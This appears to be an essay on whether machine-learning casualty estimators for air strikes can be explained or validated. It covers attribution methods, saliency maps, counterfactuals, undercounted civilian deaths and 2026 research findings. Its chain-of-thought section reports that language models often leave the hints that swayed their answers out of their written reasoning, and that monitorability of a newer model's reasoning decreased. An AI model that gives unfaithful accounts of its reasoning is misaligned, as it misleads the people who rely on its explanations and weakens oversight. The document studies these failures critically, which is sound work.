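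The example is simplified, but the phone-based head count reported from Gaza was open to the same kind of error.

### Equally accurate models, different grounds

Suppose that, in the training data, buildings with many phones also had more floor area and more parked cars. A second network could then reach the same accuracy by relying almost entirely on floor area and cars. During the outage, it would still estimate 20 people and predict six casualties. But it would fail if, for example, the families had fled on foot and left their cars behind, and the phone-based network would do better in that case. Testing can't distinguish the two networks if phones, floor area and cars always go together in the test data.

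The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied how much of it comes from chance alone. They trained batches of 100 networks on the same data and changed only random elements of the training, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. Their smaller networks resemble the one above, with two hidden layers of 256 units. In a test on handwritten digits, networks with different starting weights averaged about 95.5 per cent accuracy, and individual networks typically differed from that average by about half a percentage point.

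Networks with almost the same accuracy could disagree about individual cases. Even when two networks gave the same answer, they could differ in which inputs seemed to matter most. Changing the starting weights produced fewer networks close to the best accuracy than changing the order of the training examples did, but it often caused more disagreement.

The evidence that models disagree is more direct than the evidence that they reach their answers on different grounds. Apicella and colleagues used attribution methods to find out which inputs mattered, and they warn that a low overlap between two networks does not prove that the networks work differently inside. They also studied classification tasks, such as recognizing digits and clothing, where an answer is right or wrong, rather than counts of people. Still, *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports a similar effect for forecasts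 over time, where equally accurate models can follow different paths.

A commander who asks why the model predicted six may find no answer in the data, because the data supported several models and a random starting point may have determined which one the staff received. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, makes the reasonable point that conflicting predictions are not inherently bad. If two models give 1.2 and six for the same house, the staff knows that at least one is wrong. A staff with only the phone-based model would see 1.2 and have no conflicting estimate to prompt a check.

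### What research into model internals can do

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which internal parts of a network carry out which steps of its computation. If it worked for casualty estimators, it would show how a model reached its estimate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from the field's successes that networks are not arbitrary black boxes and that researchers can, at least in some cases, reverse-engineer them. The strongest of these successes are narrow and concern language models. In one, researchers identified the parts that continue a repeated pattern in a text. In another, they found how a model picks the right name to complete a sentence that mentions two people: some parts detect the name that has occurred twice, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

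*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a newer, broader method called the "Jacobian lens", which translates a language model's internal activity into words. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activity there would alter the words the model produces later, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. This produced a fixed conversion table for each layer. Applying the table to the activity at one point in a text gives a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model produce.

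In one experiment, the lens picked up an assessment of danger before the model started to answer. The user mentioned taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and said that the pain was gone. The lens's top words included "safe" and "maximum" when the dose was 1,000 milligrams, and "unsafe" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose.

There is also evidence that such readouts reflect something the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller model to reflect on ethical principles, which reduced its score on a test of dishonesty from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed 176 internal directions linked to words about ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. On a second test, suppressing these directions reversed only part of the improvement.

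The lens has limits that would matter to a commander. In its basic form, it covers only concepts the model can express in a single unit of text, usually a word or part of one. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a readout of "phones", "few" and "empty" would not show whether the model had inferred an empty house from the few phones. Researchers cannot make sense of some readouts, and the lens reveals little in roughly the first third of the layers.

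A damage estimator poses a more basic problem because it has no vocabulary. The lens produces words because a language model's output consists of words. For a network whose only output is a casualty figure, the same calculation would show how strongly each piece of internal activity pushes the figure up or down, but not what that activity represents. The lens would be more useful if a staff used a language model to prepare the estimate.

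Sparse autoencoders don't depend on words, so they come closer to what an estimator would need. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one thing. Benson and colleagues used this method to convert the 64 AlphaEarth numbers into 1,024 features, with about 16 active for each square of land. The features looked far tidier than the original numbers, and 88 per cent of those the researchers could assess were associated with at most one of the 20 concept groups.

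But most of the features were not associated with any of the groups, so they remained unlabeled. When Benson and colleagues replaced the learned list of features with a random one, the result looked just as tidy, because the tidiness came from allowing only a few features to be active, not from anything the method had discovered about the land. The learned features did preserve the original information much better, leaving an eighth as much of the variation unexplained. The team also tried using the learned features to detect places unlike the training data, which a staff would want to do during a phone outage, but judged the method not yet reliable enough for practical use.

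Networks that imitate physics simulations, such as the blast networks described earlier, have received less attention. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) applies the method to a network that imitates simulations of fluid flow. Its authors wrote that earlier work had focused mainly on language and vision, and they knew of no previous application to networks of this kind. None of these studies examines a model that predicts blast damage to buildings or civilian casualties.

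An estimator with 15,301 adjustable numbers would be tiny compared with a language model, so it may be easier to analyse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists size and complexity as a major obstacle. It also notes that an analysis can correctly identify one mechanism and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. An engineer might trace how the phone count raises the head count but overlook that the network also uses street lighting, which may fail in the same power cut as the phones. Even after finding the phone mechanism, the engineer would not know how many others remained.

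## Explanations produced after the prediction

An after-the-fact explanation is an account of a prediction, produced by a separate method or by the model itself after the prediction is made. An analyst who can't find the reason for an estimate of six casualties in the model's 15,301 weights could still use such a method to give the commander a ranking of the inputs, a marked-up image, a change that would lower the estimate, or a paragraph of prose.

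An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the prediction. A commander can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because an unfaithful one can sound just as plausible. Researchers can't compare it with the network's real reasons either, so they test it indirectly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a workable standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. If the explanation is "many people inside", the estimate should drop for an emptier building, and the explanation was wrong if it doesn't.

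The Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2016, according to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019). DARPA wanted models that stayed accurate while letting users understand individual decisions and anticipate future ones. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the programme's three strategies: networks that learn explainable features, models that people can read from the start, and "model induction", which infers a simpler model from a black box's behaviour. In practice, the programme concentrated largely on explaining single decisions of deep networks after the fact, according to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020). Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, one of the programme's teams, report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and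 Bad Mental Models* (2021) that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI system worked and often held on to them.

### Credit for each input

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a cost among players. The analyst picks a reference case, switches the inputs one at a time from their reference values to their actual ones, and notes how much the output changes at each switch. The credit for an input is its average change over all possible orders. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write it as

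$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that the analyst has already switched from their reference values to their actual values, and $v(S)$ is the output with only that group switched. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$.

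A simple model might predict casualties by multiplying the number of people present, $n$, by the probability that each is harmed, $p$. With $n = 20$ and $p = 0.3$, it predicts 6 casualties. In a reference case with $n = 10$ and $p = 0.1$, it predicts 1, so there are 5 casualties to explain. Changing $n$ first adds 1 casualty, and then changing $p$ adds 4. In the other order, changing $p$ adds 2 and then changing $n$ adds 3. Averaging the two orders attributes $(1+3)/2 = 2$ casualties to the number of people and $(4+2)/2 = 3$ to the probability of harm.

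With only two inputs, and $n'$ and $p'$ as the reference values, the formula shortens to

$$s_n = \frac{(n-n')(p+p')}{2}, \qquad s_p = \frac{(p-p')(n+n')}{2}$$

This makes it easy to try other reference cases for the same estimate of six:

| Reference case | Output there | Credit for presence | Credit for probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n = 10$, $p = 0.1$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $n = 2$, $p = 0.25$ | 0.5 | 4.95 | 0.55 |
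| $n = 30$, $p = 0.3$ | 9 | −3 | 0 |

A commander who saw the top row would probably look at the weapon and the aimpoint, since those affect the probability. The same commander would probably ask who is in the building if shown the middle row instead. Both rows are correct, but the top row compares the strike with a less destructive strike on a half-full building, while the middle row compares it with a similar strike on a nearly empty one. Neither comparison shows whether the probability or the number of occupants is more worth changing, because halving either one halves the estimate.

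The bottom row is more misleading for anyone who uses the credits to decide what to change. Presence has a negative credit, although each additional person adds 0.3 to the estimate. The probability has a credit of zero, although halving it would reduce the estimate to three.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to any method whose credits add up to the difference from the reference case and which, when inputs don't interact, credits each one as if it stood alone. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, meets both conditions. For model types as flexible as ordinary neural networks, there are always two models for which the method gives an input the same credit, even though raising that input slightly would raise one model's output and lower the other's. Someone who sees only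 the credit therefore has no guarantee of predicting the direction of the change better than by guessing.

Trained networks might behave better than this worst case, so the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and picked 20 test cases. From the credits alone, they tried to determine whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They then compared these answers with the correct ones, which they found by varying the input and rerunning the model. SHAP came out close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at small changes around the case sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images.

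Rerunning the model worked better than the explanations. The team calculated that about 20,000 runs would show with over 90 per cent reliability, and without false alarms, whether a model responds to a 5 per cent change in any of ten inputs, provided its output doesn't jump too abruptly. A small network could finish those runs in seconds. So if a commander asks whether the accuracy of the phone count matters, the staff should change the count and rerun the model before checking how much credit an explanation gives it.

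For real models, the analyst also has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. Setting absent inputs to zero is common, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that zero can be arbitrary. For an input that records the hour, for example, zero means midnight. Sarpong and Commey's survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), concludes that no attribution is free of such choices and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. With 50 inputs, there are about a million billion groups $S$, so the software has to sample them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists this sampling, the choice of background data, and the randomness of training among the reasons one case can receive several different explanations.

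Switching correlated inputs separately creates cases that can't exist, such as 40 active phones in a building with no floor area, and the network's output for those cases is close to meaningless. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that explanations built on such cases can mislead. An analyst can instead fill in only values that fit the known ones, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this method can credit inputs that the model never uses. In their linear model of diabetes, it credited seven of the ten inputs even though those seven had no effect on the output.

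Explanation methods can contradict one another about the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction in that research was typically below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

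*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) suggests that better software won't remove the problem. It proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the Rashomon effect. If the staff replaces the phone-based network with the one that relies on floor area, a faithful ranking has to change. A ranking that stays the same either misdescribes one of the networks or leaves the two inputs tied. A ranking can still be faithful to one fixed model, but last month's ranking may no longer apply after the model is retrained.

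In theory, attribution is better at exposing gross errors. *VARSHAP* (2025) lists its main benefits as debugging, detecting bias and checking models against expert knowledge. Suppose attribution gives a large credit to the camera's serial number in a head-count model, perhaps because one camera had filmed only crowded districts. With a fixed reference case, an input that the model ignores always gets zero credit. Apart from sampling error, the large credit therefore proves that the model uses the serial number, and an officer with no training in machine learning can see that it shouldn't. Zero credit doesn't prove that the model ignores an input, as the zero in the table shows. A commander may reject an estimate because an absurd input has a large credit, but a sensible-looking list doesn't justify accepting one.

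### Heat maps

If the model works from images, attribution scores each pixel by its contribution to the prediction, and software can display the scores as a heat map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some of these maps do not depend on what the model has learned. A commander who sees a bright patch over a courtyard could therefore wrongly conclude that the model used that part of the image.

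"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the saliency maps at each stage. This should ruin any map that reflects what the model has learned. It ruined maps based on the plain gradient (how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel) and those from a method called Grad-CAM. But maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, showed no change however much of the network was random.

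The team also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise their training images and did no better than chance on new ones, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The methods that failed produced maps much like those of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training.

Some maps changed in ways that a person might not notice. In a map made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative credits no longer resembled the original. An analyst judging the map by eye could have taken it for a sound explanation.

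*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied this test to the maps of a newer type of image classifier, and the maps changed greatly once the weights were random. Passing rules out one serious defect, but a map that depends on the weights can still misrepresent how the model used the image.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image the model's output was sensitive to. If a courtyard is highlighted, the model may have detected people there, or it may have treated an empty courtyard as evidence that the house is empty too. A commander may reasonably question an estimate when the map highlights a cloud or the wrong building, but highlighting in the right place doesn't show that the model detected the people there.

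### What would halve the estimate?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the inputs that would change the output. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define it as the nearest input for which the model gives a different answer. If a commander wants to know what would halve a casualty estimate $f(x)$, the definition becomes

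$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le \tfrac{1}{2} f(x)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of inputs. The choice of $d$ matters as much as the reference case did for credits. In the example with 20 people and a probability of 0.3, suppose the analyst measures each change as a percentage. If the distance is the sum of the percentages, the nearest solution is to halve one input and leave the other alone. If it is the straight-line distance, the nearest solution is to cut both by about 29 per cent.

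Unlike credits, counterfactuals are something anyone with access to the model can check. The staff enters the changed inputs and sees whether the estimate drops to three. Counterfactuals would also have helped in the phone outage, when the estimate fell to 1.2 because only two phones could connect. If the commander had asked what would bring the estimate back to six, the answer would have been eight more active phones, and anyone who knew about the outage would have seen the problem.

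A counterfactual shows what change in the inputs would lower the model's estimate, but that change may not make the people in the building safer. For example, the estimate falls if the residents switch off their phones, even though they are in just as much danger. Counterfactuals are more useful when they change only what the commander controls, such as the aimpoint, the fuse or the hour. Even then, someone has to check whether the house really is emptier at the suggested hour. Each counterfactual also gives only one way to lower the estimate, so an input it leaves out may still matter a great deal.

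Language models can also write counterfactuals for their own predictions, but less reliably. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make yes-or-no predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. The tables were small enough to run every possible input, so the researchers knew the smallest change that would flip each prediction. When they asked for a counterfactual without requiring the smallest change, the models usually gave one that flipped the prediction but changed the input much more than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to propose changes too small to flip the prediction. On the income data, the share of counterfactuals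 that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

For the estimate of six, the cautious error would be to claim that the estimate would halve if 18 people were inside, when it would only fall to 5.4. The opposite error would be to claim that it would halve if the building were empty, which is true but useless.

Kalyvas and colleagues found that using a larger model helps in part. They tested ten models on film reviews and pairs of sentences, and each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of counterfactuals that flipped the model's own answer. When they told the models to identify the key evidence first, the counterfactuals matched human reasoning better but flipped the answer less often, so the more convincing explanations were, on average, less faithful. Both studies used tasks with a few fixed answers, so the error rates may differ for casualty figures,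 but the remedy is still to run the model on the proposed change before telling the commander about it.

### Written rationales

If staff used a language model to prepare the estimate, they would also get an explanation in sentences. Many of these models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, then summarise it for the user. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this text "pre-interpreted" because it is already in ordinary language, which also makes it the easiest kind of explanation for a commander to read. But the model generates this text too, and the steps it describes may not be the ones that produced the figure.

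Suppose an operations officer mentions in the request that he expects about two casualties, and the model estimates two. The commander would want to know whether the remark influenced the estimate. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested a similar situation by giving 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of planted hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For hints that encouraged agreement with the user's opinion, the average was 53.9 per cent.

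Earlier tests that Young cites found acknowledgement rates of 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave results up to 13 percentage points apart. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a staff that passed on only the final answer would leave out most of them.

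Planted hints are an artificial test, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes other signs of unfaithful explanations, such as a model justifying the same answer to two logically opposed questions. It found that reasoning models gave more faithful explanations than other models, but not entirely faithful ones.

The best case for written rationales comes from the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues that proposed the prediction standard. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other language models then had to predict its answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without. The measure was

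$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the explanation has removed nine of every 30 mistakes, a gain of 30 per cent. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. This is a reason against having a language model explain a separate casualty network's predictions.

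Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its stated reason was a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, its answer was to swerve into the men. A commander who had accepted the stated reason would have expected the car to continue into the women.

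These findings are compatible with Young's, because a rationale can mention enough of the real factors to improve predictions and still leave out the one that decided the answer. A staff also cannot assume that newer models will be easier to monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with the company's earlier models.

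A commander can still use a written rationale as a list of claims to check. If it includes the claim that the school next door is closed today, someone can verify that, and if the school is open, the estimate is suspect whatever else influenced it. But a factor missing from the rationale may also have influenced the estimate. If the model's input included an officer's guess of two casualties, for example, that guess could have determined the estimate without appearing in the rationale.

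## Whether tested accuracy can replace an explanation

If explanations are this unreliable, a staff might do better to ignore them and ask how often the model's estimates have been right. Doctors do something similar with drugs. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is uncertain. Applied to casualty estimates, the argument is:

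1. People are right to rely on some drugs and instruments that they can't explain.
2. What justifies this is a record of successful tests.
3. A learned model can have such a record.
4. So a commander who has the record doesn't need an explanation.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and medical history supports the second. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from breast cancer patients because they thought this would keep the cancer from returning. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials showed that it was false. Refusing to use opaque models can also do harm. If a black box were better than the worksheet at detecting when a house is full of people, some would die because the staff preferred a method they could understand.

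The third premise causes most of the trouble, although the conclusion wouldn't quite follow even if it were true.

### Dogs, bombs and single cases

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, defends a military version of the argument, though he writes about weapons and other AI-enabled systems, not damage estimates. In his view, explanations mainly help the engineers who build and repair a system, while the soldiers who use it need to predict what it will do. He compares an opaque system to a combat assault dog. Nobody knows what the dog is thinking, but a handler who has trained with it usually predicts its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who knows more about what drives dogs. Wood also worries that armed forces could treat explanations as a formality and so give systems to people who have barely worked with them.

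The comparison with dogs fails because a handler gets feedback that a military staff may not. The handler gives a command and sees within seconds what the dog does. The staff sees the model's casualty estimate just as quickly, but may never find out how many people the strike hurt. After a year, its analysts might know that the model gives high estimates for apartment blocks at night, but not whether those estimates are right.

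Bombs are a better comparison because people can measure how far bombs land from their targets. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, describes the standard measure, "circular error probable", as the radius of the circle in which half the bombs land. It was roughly 1,200 feet for American bombers in the Second World War and 25 feet for laser-guided bombs in the war in Southeast Asia. A commander can use such a figure in planning without understanding the optics behind laser guidance.

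Chapa nevertheless thinks that deep learning is different. He argues that practice makes people proficient with such a tool, but that they need some knowledge of its inner workings to recognise when it is likely to fail. Wood puts more weight on familiarity. For casualty estimates, Chapa seems closer to right, because people learn so little from familiarity without feedback. But the education he proposes is general, so an officer who has taken a course on neural networks may know that they do badly on unfamiliar data and still not know whether this particular model counts phones.

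A model's accuracy record covers many strikes, but the commander is deciding on one. Suppose a model with an excellent record estimates that 20 people are in a building, and the commander knows that 15 displaced people moved in last week. If the model has already detected their phones, 20 is right, and adding 15 would count them twice. If its data predate their arrival, the right number is 35. The commander can't tell from the record whether the model has counted them. A dated list of the model's inputs might settle the question, so some disclosure is needed even when a model is well tested.

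### What a record would have to contain

A probability forecast is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, about 10 per cent of the strikes that a model gives a 10 per cent chance of harming a civilian do harm one. Similarly, casualty estimates are calibrated if strikes with an estimate of six cause six casualties on average. Validation is the wider task of testing whether the model is good enough for its intended use, using cases it wasn't trained on.

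Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 12 strikes in 100 harm civilians, a model that gives every strike a 12 per cent chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, but a commander can't use it to tell which strikes are riskier. Tests also have to check that the model gives higher estimates to the strikes that turn out worse. A model can also be right on average while making large errors on individual strikes. If it predicts six casualties for each of two strikes, its average is correct even when one strike hurts nobody and the other hurts 12.

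Measuring a model's accuracy requires knowing what each strike did, and militaries often don't know. Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 article by Ryan Goodman and Larry Lewis, notes that video may show several civilians killed while dozens more lie buried in the rubble. The United States acknowledged that it and its coalition partners killed 793 civilians in Iraq and Syria in 2017. According to Cambridge Blog's *Why Does Counting Civilian Casualties Matter* (2019), other monitors report well over double the official numbers. Goodman and Lewis concede that independent counts can tend to be too high, so the true figure may lie in between. Official counts also leave out civilians whom attackers wrongly labelled as combatants, according to Rona's *Much More Iceberg Below the Surface on Civilian Casualties*. If a casualty model were tested against those counts, its failure to predict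 these deaths wouldn't be recorded as an error.

Suppose 12 strikes in 100 harm civilians, but reviewers find and record only 4 of the 12. A model that predicts 4 looks perfectly calibrated against that record, even though it understates the risk threefold. If a model correctly predicts 12, it seems to overstate the risk threefold, and an engineer who adjusts it to fit the record will make it worse.

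If reviews always found a third of the cases, the staff could simply multiply by three. But harm on an open road is probably easier to see from the air than harm inside a collapsed building. The same invented 100 strikes might break down like this:

| | Strikes | Strikes that harmed civilians | Of these, found by reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on open roads | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| Buildings | 50 | 8 | 1 |
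| Total | 100 | 12 | 4 |

In an invented example, the true risk of civilian casualties is 8 per cent for strikes on roads and 16 per cent for strikes on buildings, but the rates recorded in reviews are 6 per cent and 2 per cent. A model trained on those reviews would learn that buildings are the safer targets, and testing it against other reviews with the same undercount would appear to confirm this. The direction of the error is realistic. Lewis told Defense Daily that there was "a systematic problem" of strikes on structures causing civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes.

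Undercounts can also affect later estimates. In Just Security's *Legal Implications of the Defect in Pentagon’s Civilian Casualty Assessments*, Goodman argues that because the military tries to learn from past strikes, missing casualties may distort what it expects from future ones. The official counts from Somalia would distort the estimates of a model trained on them in much the same way.

Better casualty counts would help in testing a model. CNA's *Lessons From Mosul and Raqqa* (2024) recommends that militaries work more closely with independent groups and stop dismissing outside allegations merely because their own sources can't verify them. Lewis similarly told PBS, in *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, that combining military video with other groups' information would give better estimates. If a test set records zero casualties for an allegation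 that nobody could confirm, any model that predicted no harm is scored as correct without evidence, so "unknown" is the more accurate entry.

### Strikes that never happen

Even perfect investigators couldn't check every estimate. If an estimate is high, the commander may cancel the strike, and then nobody learns whether the estimate was right. A model that greatly exaggerates the danger around warehouses could go uncorrected for years, because commanders would cancel the strikes that might prove it wrong.

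Cancellations also distort the record of the strikes that go ahead. Suppose each of 100 proposed strikes would hurt four people, and the model estimates two casualties for half of the strikes and six for the other half. The commander approves only those with estimates below five. The 50 approved strikes hurt four people each, twice the estimate. The commander therefore sees only underestimates, although the model's errors balance out over all 100 proposals.

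When the staff changes a strike instead of cancelling it, the comparison can go wrong in the opposite direction. If an estimate of six casualties leads the staff to choose a smaller bomb, and two people are hurt, the model seems to have overestimated by four. The staff can correct this by running the model again on the strike as carried out, if someone recorded the change.

A medical example shows what happens when the data leave out such changes. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Strike records may contain a similar pattern. In documents that Defense Daily describes, a strike director in Iraq said his targeting cell would typically reserve low-collateral-damage bombs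 for necessary strikes on protected buildings such as schools, mosques and hospitals. A model trained on those strikes without information about the weapon could learn that bombing schools poses relatively little risk to civilians.

Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning treatments at random and following up the patients. Nobody could ethically assign air strikes at random, which would mean carrying out some that a commander would have refused. This is the main reason the comparison with aspirin fails for a model that predicts casualties directly.

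### Sixty strikes without an underestimate

The worst cases are also rare. Suppose investigators review 60 strikes thoroughly and find that the model never underestimated the casualties by more than an agreed margin. That sounds reassuring. But if the true rate of such underestimates were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 60 strikes would still be

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

or nearly one in twenty. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the highest rate $p$ that the reviews can't rule out satisfies

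$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

A record of 60 reviewed strikes with no serious underestimate is compatible with a true rate of about one in 20, or 50 in a campaign of 1,000 strikes. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 strikes without an underestimate, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. If the reviews catch only a third of the underestimates, the same 60 clean reviews are compatible with a true rate of almost 15 per cent.

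The calculation also assumes that the 60 strikes are independent and resemble the next strike. A staff learns much less from 60 strikes on the same district in the same month than from 60 in different places, because a single error about the district would affect all the estimates.

A model's test record is even less reliable under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training. Wood accepts that training can't include every scenario from every angle and in every kind of weather. Even the record for bombs has this problem. Chapa gives a circular error of 30 feet for unguided bombs in the 1991 Gulf War, where crews bombed from medium to high altitude, but the measurement comes from peacetime training at low altitude. Civilian behaviour probably varies far more than the flight of a bomb. In one war, families flee before the fighting arrives, while in another an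 armed group keeps them in their houses. A head-count model's good record from months when the phones worked doesn't show that it will be accurate during an outage.

### The table-based method's own record

The table-based method apparently lacks a record of tested accuracy too, so it would be unfair to demand one only from learned models. Goodman and Lewis wrote in a 2018 article that the US estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data" to test its accuracy. (They use "calibrated" more broadly than above, to mean compared with real outcomes and corrected.) Defense Daily's report on this, from about January 2021, relies on their article. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, which Sarah Sewall and Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff in 2010, had already asked for real-world data to validate the method and its tools.

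Nearly all of this evidence comes from Lewis. He co-wrote the 2010 study, the 2018 article and the 2022 report with Ilachinski that found the same gap, and he was Defense Daily's main source. Still, the Pentagon's response does little to contradict him. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it wasn't practical to develop statistics that isolate how much a particular tool reduces civilian casualties. The tools in question included DCiDE, software that analysts use to produce the estimates. Lewis replied that such statistics were practical and necessary, given the differences he and others had observed between predicted and actual damage.

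The spokesman may be right about reducing casualties, because measuring a reduction would require estimating how many people the same strikes would have hurt without the tool. Testing accuracy is simpler, because it only requires comparing each estimate with what happened.

The assessment at the end of the US targeting cycle already provides some of the material for testing a method's accuracy, and Goodman credits the Army with trying to apply lessons from past strikes through its "Civilian Casualty Mitigation Cycle". To test the method rather than review individual strikes, someone has to keep each estimate together with the later findings, including for strikes where nobody reported harm, and then look for patterns. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment, observes that efforts to account for harm after a strike support learning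 but sometimes take second place to efforts to prevent harm. Lewis told Defense Daily that progress was lacking because nobody was responsible for the work and it had no dedicated resources.

A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how even a careful comparison can miss a severe case. American forces dropped a guided bomb on a building to kill two snipers. According to the Pentagon, the bomb also set off explosives planted by the Islamic State. Goodman and Lewis put the number of civilians killed at 105. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and earlier analysis had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. Because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops nearby, planners didn't make even an informal damage estimate just before the attack. The investigating officer concluded that the approving commander didn't know more than 100 civilians were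 in the building, and would have refused the strike if he had.

A study that compared estimates with outcomes might leave this strike out because there was no fresh estimate. If it included the strike, defenders of the tables could fairly reply that the method isn't meant to cover secondary explosions. But the commander still needed to know that the building was full, and he couldn't have learned that from even a perfect table of blast effects.

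If the worksheet has no record of tested accuracy, the main reason to rely on it is that a commander can question its steps. A learned model without such a record offers neither tested accuracy nor steps to question. Both methods could be run on the same strikes to see which is more accurate, but if reviews miss many victims, this comparison favours whichever method gives lower numbers. In the earlier example with 12 harmful strikes, it would favour the model that predicts 4.

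### Testing in simulated wars

Because real outcomes are scarce, developers can also test how a model behaves in invented situations. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, did this with the language models GPT-4o (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 (Google) and Llama 3.1 (Meta). Each simulation put six fictional nations into a crisis, with one model playing all of them for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from sending messages to bombing a hospital. A further prompt then summarised the results for the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

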